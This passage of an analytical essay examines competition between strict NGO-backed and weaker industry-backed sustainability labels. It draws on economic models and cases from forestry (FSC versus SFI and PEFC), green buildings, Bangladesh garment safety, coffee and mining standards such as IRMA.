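Some firms return to the NGO's label, but about five times as many give up certification. The two effects cancel exactly, as they did when the industry's label entered, because costs are evenly spread. With other cost distributions, a small attack helps if more firms are undecided between the two labels than between the industry's label and no label, and does harm if fewer are. The NGO gains members in either case, so it would count the attack as a success if it judged by its own membership.

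The attack does more damage if it makes buyers cynical about labels in general. If the premium for the NGO's own label also fell, by just 5%, total improvement in the example would drop by about 8%. An NGO that earns fees from its own label has a financial interest in discrediting a competitor, and buyers who know this may trust its criticism less.

Harbaugh and colleagues call a label "focal" when buyers expect every firm that qualifies for it to carry it. Buyers learn more when a label is focal, even if it is not the strictest, because they can infer that firms without it do not qualify. If the industry's label could become focal and the NGO's could not, a successful attack on the industry's label might leave buyers knowing less. They suggest that an NGO might do better to accept a less demanding label that is more likely to become focal. But their model treats quality as fixed, so it leaves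 out any improvements firms would make to meet a stricter standard.

The content of the criticism matters too. If critics say that nobody checks an association's members, the association can hire outside auditors, which may leave its label stronger than before. Criticism that the standard itself is weak is harder to answer without tightening the standard.

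## What happened when two labels competed in forestry?

Campaigners complained that the forest industry was checking itself under its own labels, and that the labels' standards were too weak. The industry labels changed a great deal in response to the first complaint and rather less in response to the second. They also came to cover more forest than the NGOs' own label.

### From a failed treaty to rival labels

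Forest certification grew out of governments' failure to agree on a treaty. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, environmental groups and northern governments proposed a binding convention to slow tropical deforestation. According to Overdevest and Zeitlin's *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (2012), developing countries led by Malaysia rejected it because they feared for their economic growth and suspected disguised protectionism. The summit produced only non-binding principles. Trade rules also made it hard for a country to act alone. Austria had to withdraw a ban on unsustainably harvested tropical wood after exporting countries complained under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization.

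A private label avoided both obstacles, since it needed no treaty and banned no imports. Environmental groups hoped it would achieve more than governments had, according to Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* In 1993 a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund joined with some businesses, foundations and social organisations to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC).

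The FSC's members vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, which members from richer and poorer countries share equally. Standards need a supermajority, so neither timber companies wanting looser rules nor campaigners wanting stricter ones can change them alone. The FSC is therefore closer to an NGO with mixed aims than to the single-minded NGO in Fischer and Lyon's models.

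The American Forest and Paper Association responded a year later with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility than the FSC did. The association eventually required members to take part, so a member company had to choose between certifying and leaving. This choice was harder than the one in the models, where a firm can ignore a label without penalty.

In Europe, the first rivals to the FSC came from small landowners. Owners' associations in Finland, Sweden and Germany created the scheme now known as the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). Many of their members did not cut timber every year, so annual audits made little economic sense for them. They also worried that environmental groups with little knowledge of forestry dominated the FSC. Large industrial owners in other countries joined later.

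PEFC sets international requirements and endorses national schemes that meet them, including SFI. According to PEFC (2019), SFI adopted its 2015–2019 standards in November 2014 and submitted them for endorsement in September 2015, which led to PEFC's third assessment of revised SFI documents. SFI mainly promotes its own label but can also issue the PEFC label in the United States and Canada under certain conditions.

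Competition between labels was likely in forestry. *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* (2018), a comparison of four industries, finds that rival standards bodies are most likely where no small group of companies dominates the industry, civil society helps to govern standards and the first standard is strict. The strictness of the first standard raises the sponsor's dilemma again, because a strict label leaves most of the industry without a label.

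### Campaigns and large buyers

People who buy a table or a ream of paper seldom know which forest it came from, so American campaigners concentrated on retailers, an approach that had already had some success in Europe. Large retailers at first adopted policies favouring FSC wood only after campaigners had targeted them, and largely to end the campaigns. Overdevest and Zeitlin report that such policies later became normal business practice.

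Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, announced a preference for certified wood in 1999. It could still buy other wood, and it had only about 12% of its market in 2004, so a sawmill could lose Home Depot's business and still find customers. Most American suppliers refused FSC certification.

This kind of pressure helps explain why firms sometimes certify even when no customer pays a premium. Suppose a sawmill sells all its timber for $100 a cubic metre, and one retailer buys 30% of it. If the retailer stops taking uncertified wood, the mill has to sell that 30% elsewhere, say for $92. A certificate would save the mill an average of $2.40 per cubic metre across its whole output, even though the retailer still pays only $100.

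The retailer's policy can also decide which label wins. If it accepts only FSC wood, an FSC certificate is worth $2.40 and an SFI certificate is worth nothing. If it accepts both, each is worth $2.40, and the mill will choose the cheaper one. Sponsors therefore had good reason to fight over the wording of purchasing policies, including green building rules. The LEED standard long gave credit for FSC wood but not for SFI wood. Fischer and Lyon note that the industry coalition behind Green Globes objected to LEED's restrictions on forest products.

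Governments also buy a lot of wood, and those of Denmark, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan and New Zealand have accepted private certificates as evidence that the wood they buy is legal or sustainable.

The campaigners also attacked SFI directly in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 20 May 2005. They compared the industry's label to a fox guarding the henhouse and suggested that its initials stood for "Same-old Forest Industry". Most of the text was about who ran the label and the sponsor's conflict of interest. Hardly any of it covered what the standard required, and it left out how large a clear-cut the standard allowed.

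### What the two standards require

The two American programmes' written standards have a lot in common. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* notes that both cover harvesting, wildlife, soil, water and planning. SFI's standard is generally more flexible, while the FSC's has more requirements about what managers must do in the forest.

*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared the two programmes on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. The table shows some of the differences.

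| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy that commits the company to recognise and respect their rights |
| Protected areas | Conserve or restore a representative area of natural ecosystems | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally map it as conservation forest, and leave the oldest trees standing | Support and take part in conservation programmes |
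| Clearing forest for other uses | Prohibited, except in limited areas where it brings lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Threatened species | Survey for them, or assume that they are present | A programme to protect them at known sites |
| Public reporting | Required on public and private land | Required on public land |

The wording of rules on threatened species can affect a company's incentive to look for them. Under the FSC's rule, a company that doesn't look for a rare salamander has to manage the forest as if the salamander lived there. A rule that covers only known sites gives the company less reason to look, because each new discovery could add to its obligations.

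Both sponsors have since revised their standards. SFI (2022) lists 17 objectives and 114 indicators, the detailed requirements for meeting them. One objective is to recognise and respect Indigenous Peoples' rights, and others concern climate and fire. The new American standard from FSC (2026) took effect in April 2026, and companies that already hold certificates have 18 months to switch to it.

If logging might affect a tribe's legal or customary rights, the FSC requires the company to seek the tribe's free, prior and informed consent and not to start until it has it. If the tribe does not want to take part in the process, the company must still uphold the tribe's rights and record how it has done so. The consent requirement does not cover rights that are still in dispute. Where a tribe cares about a place but holds no rights there, the company must invite its views but does not need its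 consent.

In plantations, the FSC generally limits each clear-cut to 80 acres. On the Pacific coast, plantations on former natural forest land may have larger clear-cuts if the company can justify them, but the average may not exceed 100 acres. The company must also leave an average of at least four large living trees and two standing dead ones per acre. Limits in natural forest vary by region. SFI has long limited the average clear-cut to 120 acres, with exceptions for emergencies such as insect outbreaks. An average allows much more variation than a cap, so a company with three clear-cuts of 40, 60 and 260 acres would meet SFI's limit.

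**Protected areas.** The FSC requires a company to keep or restore at least 15% of a forest's total area in a natural or semi-natural state if the company's predecessors converted more than 5% of the forest from natural ecosystems to plantation before 1994. On a 10,000-acre property where 600 acres were converted, the company must keep or restore at least 1,500 acres. All plantations on public land that once held natural forest must return to natural forest as quickly as feasible.

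In the Appalachians, the FSC's default buffer along a year-round stream is 80 feet wide on gentle ground and 165 feet on the steepest slopes, so a company on steep ground may have to restrict logging on twice as much land per mile of stream as one on gentle ground. Companies may cut almost nothing in the 25 feet nearest the water. In the Southeast, the FSC sets no fixed widths and bases the buffers on each state's recommended practices, so the gap between the two labels depends partly on where the forest is.

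### How much forest each label covers

Fischer and Lyon cite figures from 2012 showing that the FSC had certified 143 million hectares, while SFI and the other PEFC labels had certified 232 million. Together they covered about 13% of the world's productive forests.

The area certified by the FSC grew from 21 million hectares in 2000 to 200 million in 2019, according to *Seeing the trees for the forest* (Depoorter and Marx, 2022), which rebuilt the record from archived web pages. Growth averaged 18% a year up to 2013 and only 1.7% a year afterwards. The total reached 226 million hectares in mid-2021, but half of the increase since 2019 came from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FSC suspended trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus, and its total fell to roughly 160 million hectares. PEFC also lost its Russian forests but remained the larger scheme.

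Adding the FSC and PEFC totals overstates how much forest is certified, because many owners hold both certificates. In Chile, for example, the FSC covered about 13% of forests in 2019, and 70% of that area was also certified to PEFC. About 4% of Chile's forests therefore had only the FSC's label. In Finland, where PEFC covered almost all forests by the early 2000s, the FSC has since reached about 7%, mostly on land that PEFC had already certified.

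In Fischer and Lyon's models, no firm would hold both labels. A product's price depends on the strictest standard it meets, so a firm with the strict label would gain nothing by paying for the weak one as well. Forest owners who do hold both probably sell to different customers who ask for different labels. Double certification also weakens the usual objection to a rival label, since an owner who adds PEFC to an FSC certificate still has to meet the FSC's rules.

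Where the labels divide the market, the split is largely by type of owner. PEFC covers 30% of French forests and 83% of Austrian ones, while the FSC covers 0.2% and 0.01%. Small private owners hold about three-quarters of the forest in both countries. The FSC does better where the state is a large owner. In the United States, the two programmes together cover a third of commercially harvested timberland, including most of what corporations own, according to Judge-Lord and colleagues. The FSC covered 4.7% of all American forests in 2019.

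### Did rivalry pull the standards up or down?

Overdevest and Zeitlin argue that competition raised the labels' standards. They draw partly on Overdevest's earlier research, which included 40 interviews with people involved in American certification. When industry labels appeared, NGOs published detailed comparisons to show how far these labels fell short of the FSC. At first the industry schemes had no independent audits, no regular revisions, and no outside groups in their governance. Retailers, governments and the World Bank also began comparing labels, because their reputations depended on the ones they accepted.

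The NGOs had expected these buyers to reject the industry labels, but the industry sponsors feared this and closed many of the gaps. By 2010 the rival schemes had moved closer to the FSC on governance, audits, consultation and revision. A later World Wildlife Fund study found that PEFC's 2010 revision had brought it "much closer" to an international code of good practice for standard-setters. Overdevest and Zeitlin call the process "benchmarking for equivalence" and think that without it the competition could easily have become a race to the bottom.

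The FSC changed too. It simplified its procedures for small forests and allowed owners to certify as a group to share the cost. It also introduced a label for products only partly made of certified wood. Some researchers see such changes as concessions to the market. Overdevest and Zeitlin reply that it may just be more sensible to audit farmers less often if they rarely cut trees.

In the models, an NGO facing a rival can only tighten or loosen its standard. Group certification gave the FSC another way to compete, because it lowers a forest owner's costs without loosening the standard. Suppose an audit costs $3,000. An owner with 100 hectares pays $30 a hectare, but if ten such owners can share one audit that costs $6,000, each pays $6 a hectare. Owners who had rejected the label because of the audit fee might then join.

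Most of the convergence that Overdevest and Zeitlin document is in procedure, such as independent audits and broader governance. Judge-Lord and colleagues looked at the requirements themselves and found a different pattern. They distinguish three things that people often mean by a "strict" standard. For logging near streams, they would be:

- **Scope:** whether the standard deals with streams at all.
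- **Prescriptiveness:** whether it sets a mandatory requirement, or only asks the company to have a policy.
- **Policy settings:** what the requirement is, such as a buffer of 80 feet or 165.

The scope of both American standards hardly changed between 2008 and 2016. They already covered much the same issues, and both added carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC's did so by more, and the gap widened, a pattern Judge-Lord and colleagues call "upwardly divergent". The SFI standard often had language similar to the FSC's but lacked the mandatory thresholds that would cost companies money.

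The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. For example, SFI asks companies to train people on wages, safety and workers' rights, which can help them avoid accidents and lawsuits. Companies might do these things anyway, but a trade association can also organise work that helps every member and that no single company would pay for, such as research or improving the industry's reputation. Requiring such work could be good for both profits and forests.

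These two accounts can be reconciled. The procedural changes began in the 1990s, when some industry schemes had no independent audits at all. The issue-by-issue comparison starts in 2008, after much of that change, and leaves out auditing and enforcement. SFI could have caught up on how it checks companies while falling further behind on what it requires of them.

The measured divergence also depends on the years compared. In July 2010, the FSC approved a new US national standard with far more requirements than the template it replaced, whereas SFI made a series of smaller revisions. A large part of the divergence therefore seems to come from a single FSC document. The FSC's next full revision did not take effect until 2026, and SFI issued another new standard in the meantime. A comparison from 2011 to 2025 could well show a narrower gap.

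Neither account finds a race to the bottom, but that does not prove rivalry raised the standards. Retailers were demanding more from both labels throughout this period, and the sponsors may have been responding to them. Judge-Lord and colleagues make the same point about carbon, where they could not tell whether one programme had followed the other or both had reacted to something else.

### What happened in the forests

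All of this concerns the written standards. Overdevest and Zeitlin criticize comparisons of forest labels for relying on these texts, and they argue that strict rules may not suit every forest. For instance, a ban on clear-cutting might do little for a species that needs open ground.

Some evidence suggests that certification changes how companies log. Researchers who studied Norway and Sweden in the mid-2000s thought it had probably reduced environmental damage there, but knew too little about its effects on the forests to say by how much. Depoorter and Marx cite databases of studies that include positive findings for the FSC, but acknowledge that researchers still dispute how effective it is. None of this evidence shows whether a hectare under the FSC does better than a similar hectare under SFI.

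Such a comparison would have to account for owners choosing their own label. A company that already manages its land well can meet the FSC's standard cheaply, so FSC forests might look better even if the label had changed nothing. The ideal study would follow similar forests for several years before and after certification.

The FSC already has some of the necessary data. Auditors publish summaries of their inspections, including the rules each company broke, and certified owners must monitor tree growth, wildlife and the effects of logging. But in 2012 the FSC was not pooling these results to find out which practices worked best.

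In 2022 Canadian environmental groups also complained to the country's Competition Bureau that SFI's sustainability claims were misleading, and the bureau opened an inquiry the following year. An inquiry does not mean that the claims are false. The complaint does show that the sponsor of a label promising "sustainable" forestry risks more than losing buyers, because a regulator can ask for evidence to support that promise.

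### How well the models fit

Several of Fischer and Lyon's predictions match what happened in forestry. The industry's label is the weaker one, and industry-backed labels together cover more land. Firms have also sorted themselves roughly by cost. Overdevest and Zeitlin report that progressive companies and those already subject to strict state rules tended to join the FSC, while many large timber companies and small landowners chose its rivals.

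The widening gap between the American standards also resembles what the 2014 model would predict if the FSC had tightened its standard for reasons of its own. In the worked example, if the NGO raised its standard from 5 to 9, the association's best reply would rise only from about 1.14 to 1.53, nearly doubling the gap between them.

But the model also predicts that a stricter label loses members, and Depoorter and Marx see no decline in the area of American forest certified by the FSC between 2008 and 2016. Perhaps certified companies already met many of the new requirements, or demand for FSC wood grew enough to offset the extra cost.

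The most important prediction is that a weaker label can help or harm, depending on whether it mainly recruits uncertified firms or takes members from the stricter label. The American case is a poor test because SFI appeared only a year after the FSC, before the FSC had built up members who could switch. South Korea and China are better tests because the FSC had been there for years before PEFC arrived.

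In South Korea, six of the FSC's eight certified forest managers dropped out in 2018 and 2019. Most were public agencies, and they chose PEFC instead. In China, the FSC lost a few large forest owners at about the time PEFC entered, and Depoorter and Marx think they may have switched to PEFC. If we assume that all the land the FSC lost went to PEFC and the rest of PEFC's land was previously uncertified, we can calculate how strict PEFC would have to be to keep total improvement from falling.

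| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| FSC area at its height | Almost 400,000 ha | 3.4 million ha |
| FSC area after PEFC's entry | 36,000 ha | About 1 million ha |
| PEFC area after entry | 450,000 ha | About 6 million ha |
| Share of PEFC's land that came from the FSC | 81% | 40% |
| Strictness PEFC needs, relative to the FSC, to avoid a loss | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are calculated from the areas above them. In South Korea, about 364,000 hectares would have moved from the FSC's standard to PEFC's, and only 86,000 would be new. PEFC would have to improve each hectare at least 81% as much as the FSC did, or the forests as a whole would be worse off. In China, where PEFC brought in far more new land, 40% would be enough.

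These are rough figures. Some of the land that left the FSC may not have joined PEFC, and owners who switched may have kept their old practices. Without PEFC, the FSC might also have kept growing in China, although its growth in South Korea had already stopped in 2013. Still, PEFC's entry looks much more likely to have done harm in South Korea than in China.

Even a rough calculation of this kind is impossible for the United States, because nobody knows what SFI's members would have done if it had not existed. Some might have joined the FSC under pressure from retailers. Others might have stayed uncertified, or the FSC might have relaxed its standard to recruit them. Most American suppliers refused FSC certification, but an easier label was available or on its way, so their refusal is weak evidence of what they would have done without one.

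Other countries are only a limited guide. In Croatia, where PEFC has little or no presence, the state owns 71% of the forests and has certified 95% of those to FSC standards, so a strict label covers about two-thirds of the country's forests. But that took a decision by a single owner, whereas in much of the United States the FSC would have had to persuade private companies and families one at a time.

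## Do other industries show the same pattern?

Researchers know a lot about forestry partly because the conflict between its labels has been so public, so it is a poor basis for general claims. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017) instead studied as many labels as they could in *The institutional design of ecolabels*. Their study is the basis for the LSE Business Review article that recommends using the sponsor as a guide to a label's strength.

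### Does the sponsor predict the rules?

Darnall and her co-authors started with a directory of 436 labels and kept the 352 that had headquarters in an OECD country, were still operating in mid-2014 and gave contact details online. They obtained complete answers for 189, mostly from the labels' own managers. Independent organisations sponsored 117 of the labels, industry associations 41 and governments 31. The independent group includes standard-setting bodies that do not campaign, so it is broader than the NGOs in the models.

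The study measured strength with seven yes-or-no questions about whether a label had a given rule.

| Rule | Independent | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must supply specific performance data | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Sponsor assesses environmental or social impacts | 70% | 71% | 46% |
| Firms must improve over time | 62% | 61% | 44% |
| Outside audits | 64% | 68% | 49% |
| Outside certification | 68% | 55% | 54% |
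| Corrective action reports | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| Public audit or assessment reports | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| Average number of the seven rules | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The last row is calculated from the percentages above it and does not appear in the study. Industry labels have the fewest rules on average, as one would expect from the models, but the gap is less than one rule in seven. Government labels have almost the same average as independent ones, although the study describes them as closer to industry labels.

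Four of the seven differences between independent and industry labels are statistically significant at the 5% level, and all four favour the independent labels. Industry sponsors require performance data more often, which is the exception to the pattern. Of the study's 21 comparisons between pairs of sponsor types, nine were significant at the looser 10% level. Chance alone would produce about two, so the pattern is probably real even if some of the individual differences are not.

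The sponsor is still a weak guide to any particular label. On these figures, if one independent and one industry label are picked at random, there is a 33% chance that only the independent label requires outside audits and an 18% chance that only the industry label does. In the remaining half of cases, the two labels have the same rule. Many labels also don't name their sponsor. Only 63% of independent labels, 68% of industry labels and 39% of government labels do.

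Industry labels made up 30% of the eligible labels but only 22% of the sample. The researchers suspect that managers of weak industry labels were less willing to answer, which would mean the true gap is wider. That is plausible, but nobody checked the answers against the labels' rules, and managers of any label have a reason to describe it generously.

A bigger problem is that the seven questions do not measure stringency as the models define it. The answers could be identical for a label that requires an 80-foot buffer along streams and one that requires 10 feet. The study is better evidence about how carefully sponsors run their labels than about how much they require. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* tries to measure requirements more directly by scoring 51 agricultural labels on their stringency and on the public benefits they cover.

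### Four contests

Case studies can describe the requirements in more detail, but they tend to cover contests that caused public disputes. They are unlikely to include an industry where a weak label was introduced with little publicity, or where the threat of one was enough to make the NGO soften its standard. The table compares four well-known cases.

| | Buildings | Garments | Mining | Coffee |
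|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | LEED, 1998 | Accord, May 2013 | Industry codes, from 2003 | Fairtrade, 1988, then Rainforest Alliance |
| Rival | Green Globes, in the US from 2004 | Alliance, July 2013 | IRMA, first mine audit in 2020 | UTZ, 2002, and 4C, 2006 |
| Main difference | LEED has more mandatory requirements | Same safety standard, but only the Accord was a contract with unions | IRMA gives affected communities and unions an equal vote | UTZ and especially 4C were easier to meet |
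| Adopters | Far more buildings have LEED | Mostly European brands chose the Accord, North American ones the Alliance | About 100 companies each, on very different counts | Large roasters and retailers backed the easier labels |
| Outcome | Both survive | The Alliance closed in 2018, and the Accord continued | Four industry standards are merging, without IRMA | UTZ and Rainforest Alliance merged in 2018 |

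**Buildings.** The industry-backed Green Globes is easier to earn than LEED, as expected, and it reached the United States several years later. Every LEED building has to meet a set of prerequisites before it can earn any points. Green Globes has relied more on points alone, and it excludes points that don't apply to a building from that building's total.

However, LEED has certified many times as many buildings as Green Globes, whereas in the models and in forestry the easier industry label covers more of the market. One likely reason is that LEED has four levels, from Certified to Platinum, and the lowest already serves many of the builders that an easier label might attract. LEED also had a head start with public agencies, which began to require it for their own buildings. In 2013 the US government's property agency recommended that federal agencies use either label, but by then architects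 and contractors knew LEED well.

The US Green Building Council, which sponsors LEED, also differs considerably from the NGO in the models. Its members include architects, builders and manufacturers, so LEED is already something of a compromise between industry and environmental aims.

**Garments.** In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories. In July, North American companies including Walmart and Gap launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered several hundred factories.

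Brands that joined either programme required their suppliers to accept inspections, but neither programme put a label on clothes. The case is useful because both programmes inspected factories against essentially the same technical standard, which they had agreed with Bangladeshi engineers. A comparison of their safety requirements would therefore have shown almost no difference in stringency.

The Accord was a contract with the unions that let them take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its commitments. Two such cases ended in settlements. Unions had no such power over members of the Alliance. Gap had objected to the Accord because of the legal liability.

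The Alliance probably took few members from the Accord, since its founding companies had already declined to sign the Accord. In Fischer and Lyon's terms, it had many new adopters and hardly any switchers, which is the favourable case for a rival. But some of these companies might have given in and signed the Accord if they had had no alternative.

By the end of 2018, both programmes reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards inspectors had found. The Alliance then closed as planned. In 2020 a council of manufacturers, brands and unions took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh. The brands' agreement with the unions continued as the International Accord, which later expanded to Pakistan. If the two programmes achieved similar repair rates, the Accord's stronger enforcement made less difference to the first round of repairs than its supporters expected. It may have had more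 effect on whether inspections were still taking place five years later.

Coffee has had several labels, some stricter than others. Fairtrade guarantees farmers a minimum price, and Rainforest Alliance, which Fischer and Lyon class as an NGO label, originally focused on forests and wildlife. A Dutch roaster and Guatemalan growers started UTZ, which put more weight on farm management and on tracing the beans. Then the German coffee trade and the German government helped create 4C, a deliberately basic standard. A farm can join 4C once it ends the worst practices, such as forced labour, and is supposed to improve from there.

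The models do not allow for a merger between sponsors, but UTZ and Rainforest Alliance merged in 2018. They kept the Rainforest Alliance name and wrote a single new standard, which farms began to use in 2021. Many large farms and buyers had been dealing with both organizations, so they had an interest in paying for one audit instead of two. However, UTZ was by then an independent non-profit, so the merger did not require an NGO to join with a trade association. This makes it weaker evidence that industry and NGO sponsors can settle their differences.

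### Mining: the industry labels merge

In mining, the order was reversed, and industry standards came first. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents large mining companies, adopted its principles in 2003, and the Mining Association of Canada launched Towards Sustainable Mining in 2004. The Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA) took shape afterwards, with support from NGOs, unions and buyers such as the jeweller Tiffany. It prepared for 14 years before publishing its first audit of a mine, according to BusinessGreen's *Microsoft, Tiffany help carve out new responsible mining standard*.

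The dispute is about what the industry did after IRMA arrived, not about the arrival itself, since an NGO that enters second can only raise total improvement in Fischer and Lyon's model. In 2023, ICMM, the Mining Association of Canada, the World Gold Council and the Copper Mark (a label for copper producers) set out to combine their four standards into one through the Consolidated Mining Standard Initiative.

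Six groups have equal power over IRMA: mining companies, buyers, investors, NGOs, unions and affected communities. Its standard has 428 requirements, 40 of them critical (Jardim, 2026, *Valterra Platinum's Unki mine completes first-ever IRMA renewal audit*). Audited mines can be placed at one of four levels (IRMA, 2026). To reach IRMA 50 or IRMA 75, a mine must meet the critical requirements and score at least 50% or 75%, respectively, in each of four areas, so a high score in one area can't make up for a score below the minimum in another. To reach IRMA 100, it must meet every relevant requirement.

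The lowest level, IRMA Transparency, has no pass mark. A mine earns it by undergoing an outside audit and publishing the results, which makes this level closer to a rating than to an ordinary label, although mines must volunteer for it. This partly resolves the sponsor's dilemma, because IRMA can admit a mine that performs badly without lowering its standard, as long as the mine agrees to publish its results. Many mines will not agree, and IRMA keeps self-assessments confidential unless the company chooses to share them.

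*Overview of the Copper Mark Standards* (Amster, 2026) lists the industry's reasons for merging standards, which include reducing confusion, cutting duplicate audits and giving a common answer to governments that are considering their own rules. The partners also want companies to be able to use the standard without joining an association.

The argument about confusion has some theoretical support. In the model by Harbaugh and his colleagues, buyers who cannot rank labels expect a labelled product to have a quality of 0.57 when there are five labels and 0.63 when there are two. Replacing four industry standards with one would raise expected quality by that amount if buyers could not rank the labels, but the manufacturers who buy most metal probably can.

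The Copper Mark is to own and run the new mining standard under a new board. *The Consolidated Mining Standard*, Hodgkins's critique for the campaign group Public Citizen, calls this board multistakeholder "in name only". Mining companies have four of its 16 votes, and the companies that buy from them have another four. Indigenous Peoples, labour, human rights groups and environmental groups have one guaranteed vote each. The remaining four go to a loosely defined mixture of academics, international bodies and others.

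A decision needs 70% of the votes, which Hodgkins says gives the mining industry something near a veto. With 16 votes, a proposal needs 12 to pass, so five can block it. The four mining companies therefore need only one ally to stop a stricter rule, but so do the four directors for Indigenous Peoples, labour, human rights and the environment to stop a laxer one.

The rule mainly protects whatever text the board starts with, and industry bodies led the writing of that text, so an NGO that wants to tighten the standard later will have the harder task. Hodgkins also objects that, unlike at IRMA, constituencies do not elect the directors, and that directors must speak with one voice in public. A campaigning group that took a seat would therefore give up one of its main ways of applying pressure.

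In September 2024, 25 NGOs, community organisations and unions warned the four partners of a race to the bottom (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Civil society organisations and unions express renewed concern*, 2024). The industry's side points to its first public consultation, in which 63% of respondents said the proposed system met or exceeded expectations (Mining Weekly, *ICMM confirms progress with CMSI, expects board appointments in early 2026*). That figure depends on who replied, and Hodgkins says the initiative's own report on the consultation showed little participation by frontline communities.

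*An Assessment of Third-Party Assurance and Accreditation Schemes* (2024), by Lead the Charge, a coalition of advocacy groups, scored eight schemes that carmakers use. IRMA scored 88%, the Copper Mark 50%, Towards Sustainable Mining 38% and ICMM's system 16%.

This result is weaker evidence against industry labels than it looks, because part of it is built into the scoring. The criteria include whether civil society shares control of the scheme, along with audits, transparency, corrective action and complaints. A scheme controlled by industry loses points for that control, so the scores are not independent evidence that industry control leads to lax requirements.

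Judging by the scores, the merger's effect may depend heavily on which of its predecessors the new standard resembles. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores measured how much each mine improves. If the new standard matched the Copper Mark's 50, each mine that left IRMA for it would lose 38 points, and one new recruit would more than make up for that. If it matched ICMM's 16, each mine that left would lose 72 points, and it would take four or five new recruits to offset the loss. Even without new recruits, the merger could do some good by bringing ICMM's members up to the Copper Mark's level.

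IRMA says that 113 mining companies are implementing its standard at mines in 39 countries, and that mines producing 53% of the world's lithium have been assessed or are being assessed. It does not define "implementing", and the first step is a self-assessment with no time limit. The Copper Mark says it has provided assurance at more than 100 sites. The Mining Association of Canada expects the consolidated standard to cover almost 100 companies and about 600 facilities "over time". Neither side can yet claim wider adoption, because IRMA's count includes companies that have only started the process and the figure for the consolidated standard is a forecast.

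Carmakers and governments may decide the competition between mining standards, much as retailers did in forestry. Lead the Charge found that 78% of the carmakers it assessed used at least one such scheme. European Union rules on conflict minerals and batteries allow officials to recognise private schemes as a way of meeting legal duties. If officials recognised both standards, a mining company would have much less reason to choose the harder one.

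In October 2025 the Consolidated Mining Standard Initiative expected to launch the final version of the industry's standard in the first half of 2026, but according to Amster it was still under development on 30 June. The Copper Mark changed its name to Veramark Assurance in October 2026 (Cassels 2026, *Copper Mark becomes Veramark Assurance, broadens horizons*). Nobody yet knows whether mines will leave IRMA for the industry's standard.

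### What a certificate can miss

None of these comparisons shows how much less harm certified mines do. *When Assurance Fails* (2026) describes one mine whose certificate is hard to reconcile with the complaints against it. The Copper Mark approved the Batu Hijau copper and gold mine in Indonesia in July 2024. In October 2026 it still listed the mine as fully meeting every applicable criterion, although the Cek Bocek, an Indigenous community, had filed a formal grievance 14 months earlier. The community says that the company never obtained its consent and that mining threatens its forest and ancestral burial sites.

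Much of the dispute concerns Elang, a second mine the same company plans to build nearby. Elang would rely on Batu Hijau's processing plant but lies outside the area the certificate covers. An auditor could therefore apply every rule correctly without examining the community's main complaint. Indonesian authorities also disagree about whether to recognise the Cek Bocek's territory, which affects whether rules on Indigenous consent apply. The case study takes the community's side, and a single mine can't show how often such problems occur.

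Schemes that include civil society have similar problems. Lead the Charge describes how the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative gave provisional certification to a bauxite company in Guinea that had been in formal mediation with 13 communities since 2019 over resettlement and compensation. It also cites a review of eight raw-material schemes by the NGO Germanwatch, which found that none could ensure that members met the scheme's own standard and judged even IRMA, the best of them, suitable only to a limited degree.

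Part of the reason is that audits are short and may miss child labour or intimidation of union members. As in forestry, a proper test would have to track pollution, injuries or land disputes at certified and uncertified sites over time. The models assume full compliance. If mines do only half of what their certificates require, and the shortfall differs between labels, the standards may rank differently in their effects than on paper.

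### Lyon and his critic

Thomas Lyon, Fischer's co-author, responded in the trade press to an article whose author welcomed competition between labels, expecting the weaker ones to disappear or merge and leave better labels and less confusion. According to Trellis's summary, Lyon argued that competition between labels and labels from sponsors other than NGOs both lead to more environmental damage. The article's author replied that strict labels do not always achieve the most.

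The evidence differs for the two parts of Lyon's claim. The first is that NGO labels are generally stricter. The building and mining cases support this, and Darnall and colleagues' survey supports it modestly. The garment case shows that two programmes can share a technical standard but differ in how well outsiders can enforce it. "Non-NGO" is also too broad a category, because government labels did about as well as independent ones in the survey.

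The second part, that rivalry increases damage, goes further than Lyon's own research. Fischer and Lyon wrote in 2014 only that environmental benefits "may be smaller" with two labels than with the NGO's alone. None of the four cases shows a clear loss. The Alliance mostly brought in companies that had refused the Accord, Green Globes never displaced LEED, and in mining the industry codes came first. The cases also don't prove that rivalry was harmless, since we cannot observe what LEED or the Accord would have achieved without a competitor.

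His critic is right that a looser standard can do more good in total if enough firms adopt it, but supports this only with the hypothetical example of 5 and 20 companies discussed earlier. LEED's four levels suggest that a sponsor doesn't always have to choose between a strict standard and a widely adopted one.

The reply also argues that a widely used label can attract government demand, an effect the models leave out. The US government can require its agencies to buy electronics with the Energy Star or EPEAT label only because so many products carry them. Suppose an agency will require a label once at least ten suppliers have it. It would require an easy label with 20 suppliers but not a strict one with five, and the requirement would then attract still more suppliers to the easy label. LEED's history with public agencies fits this account well. But the same process could lock in the weaker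 label if it reached ten suppliers first.

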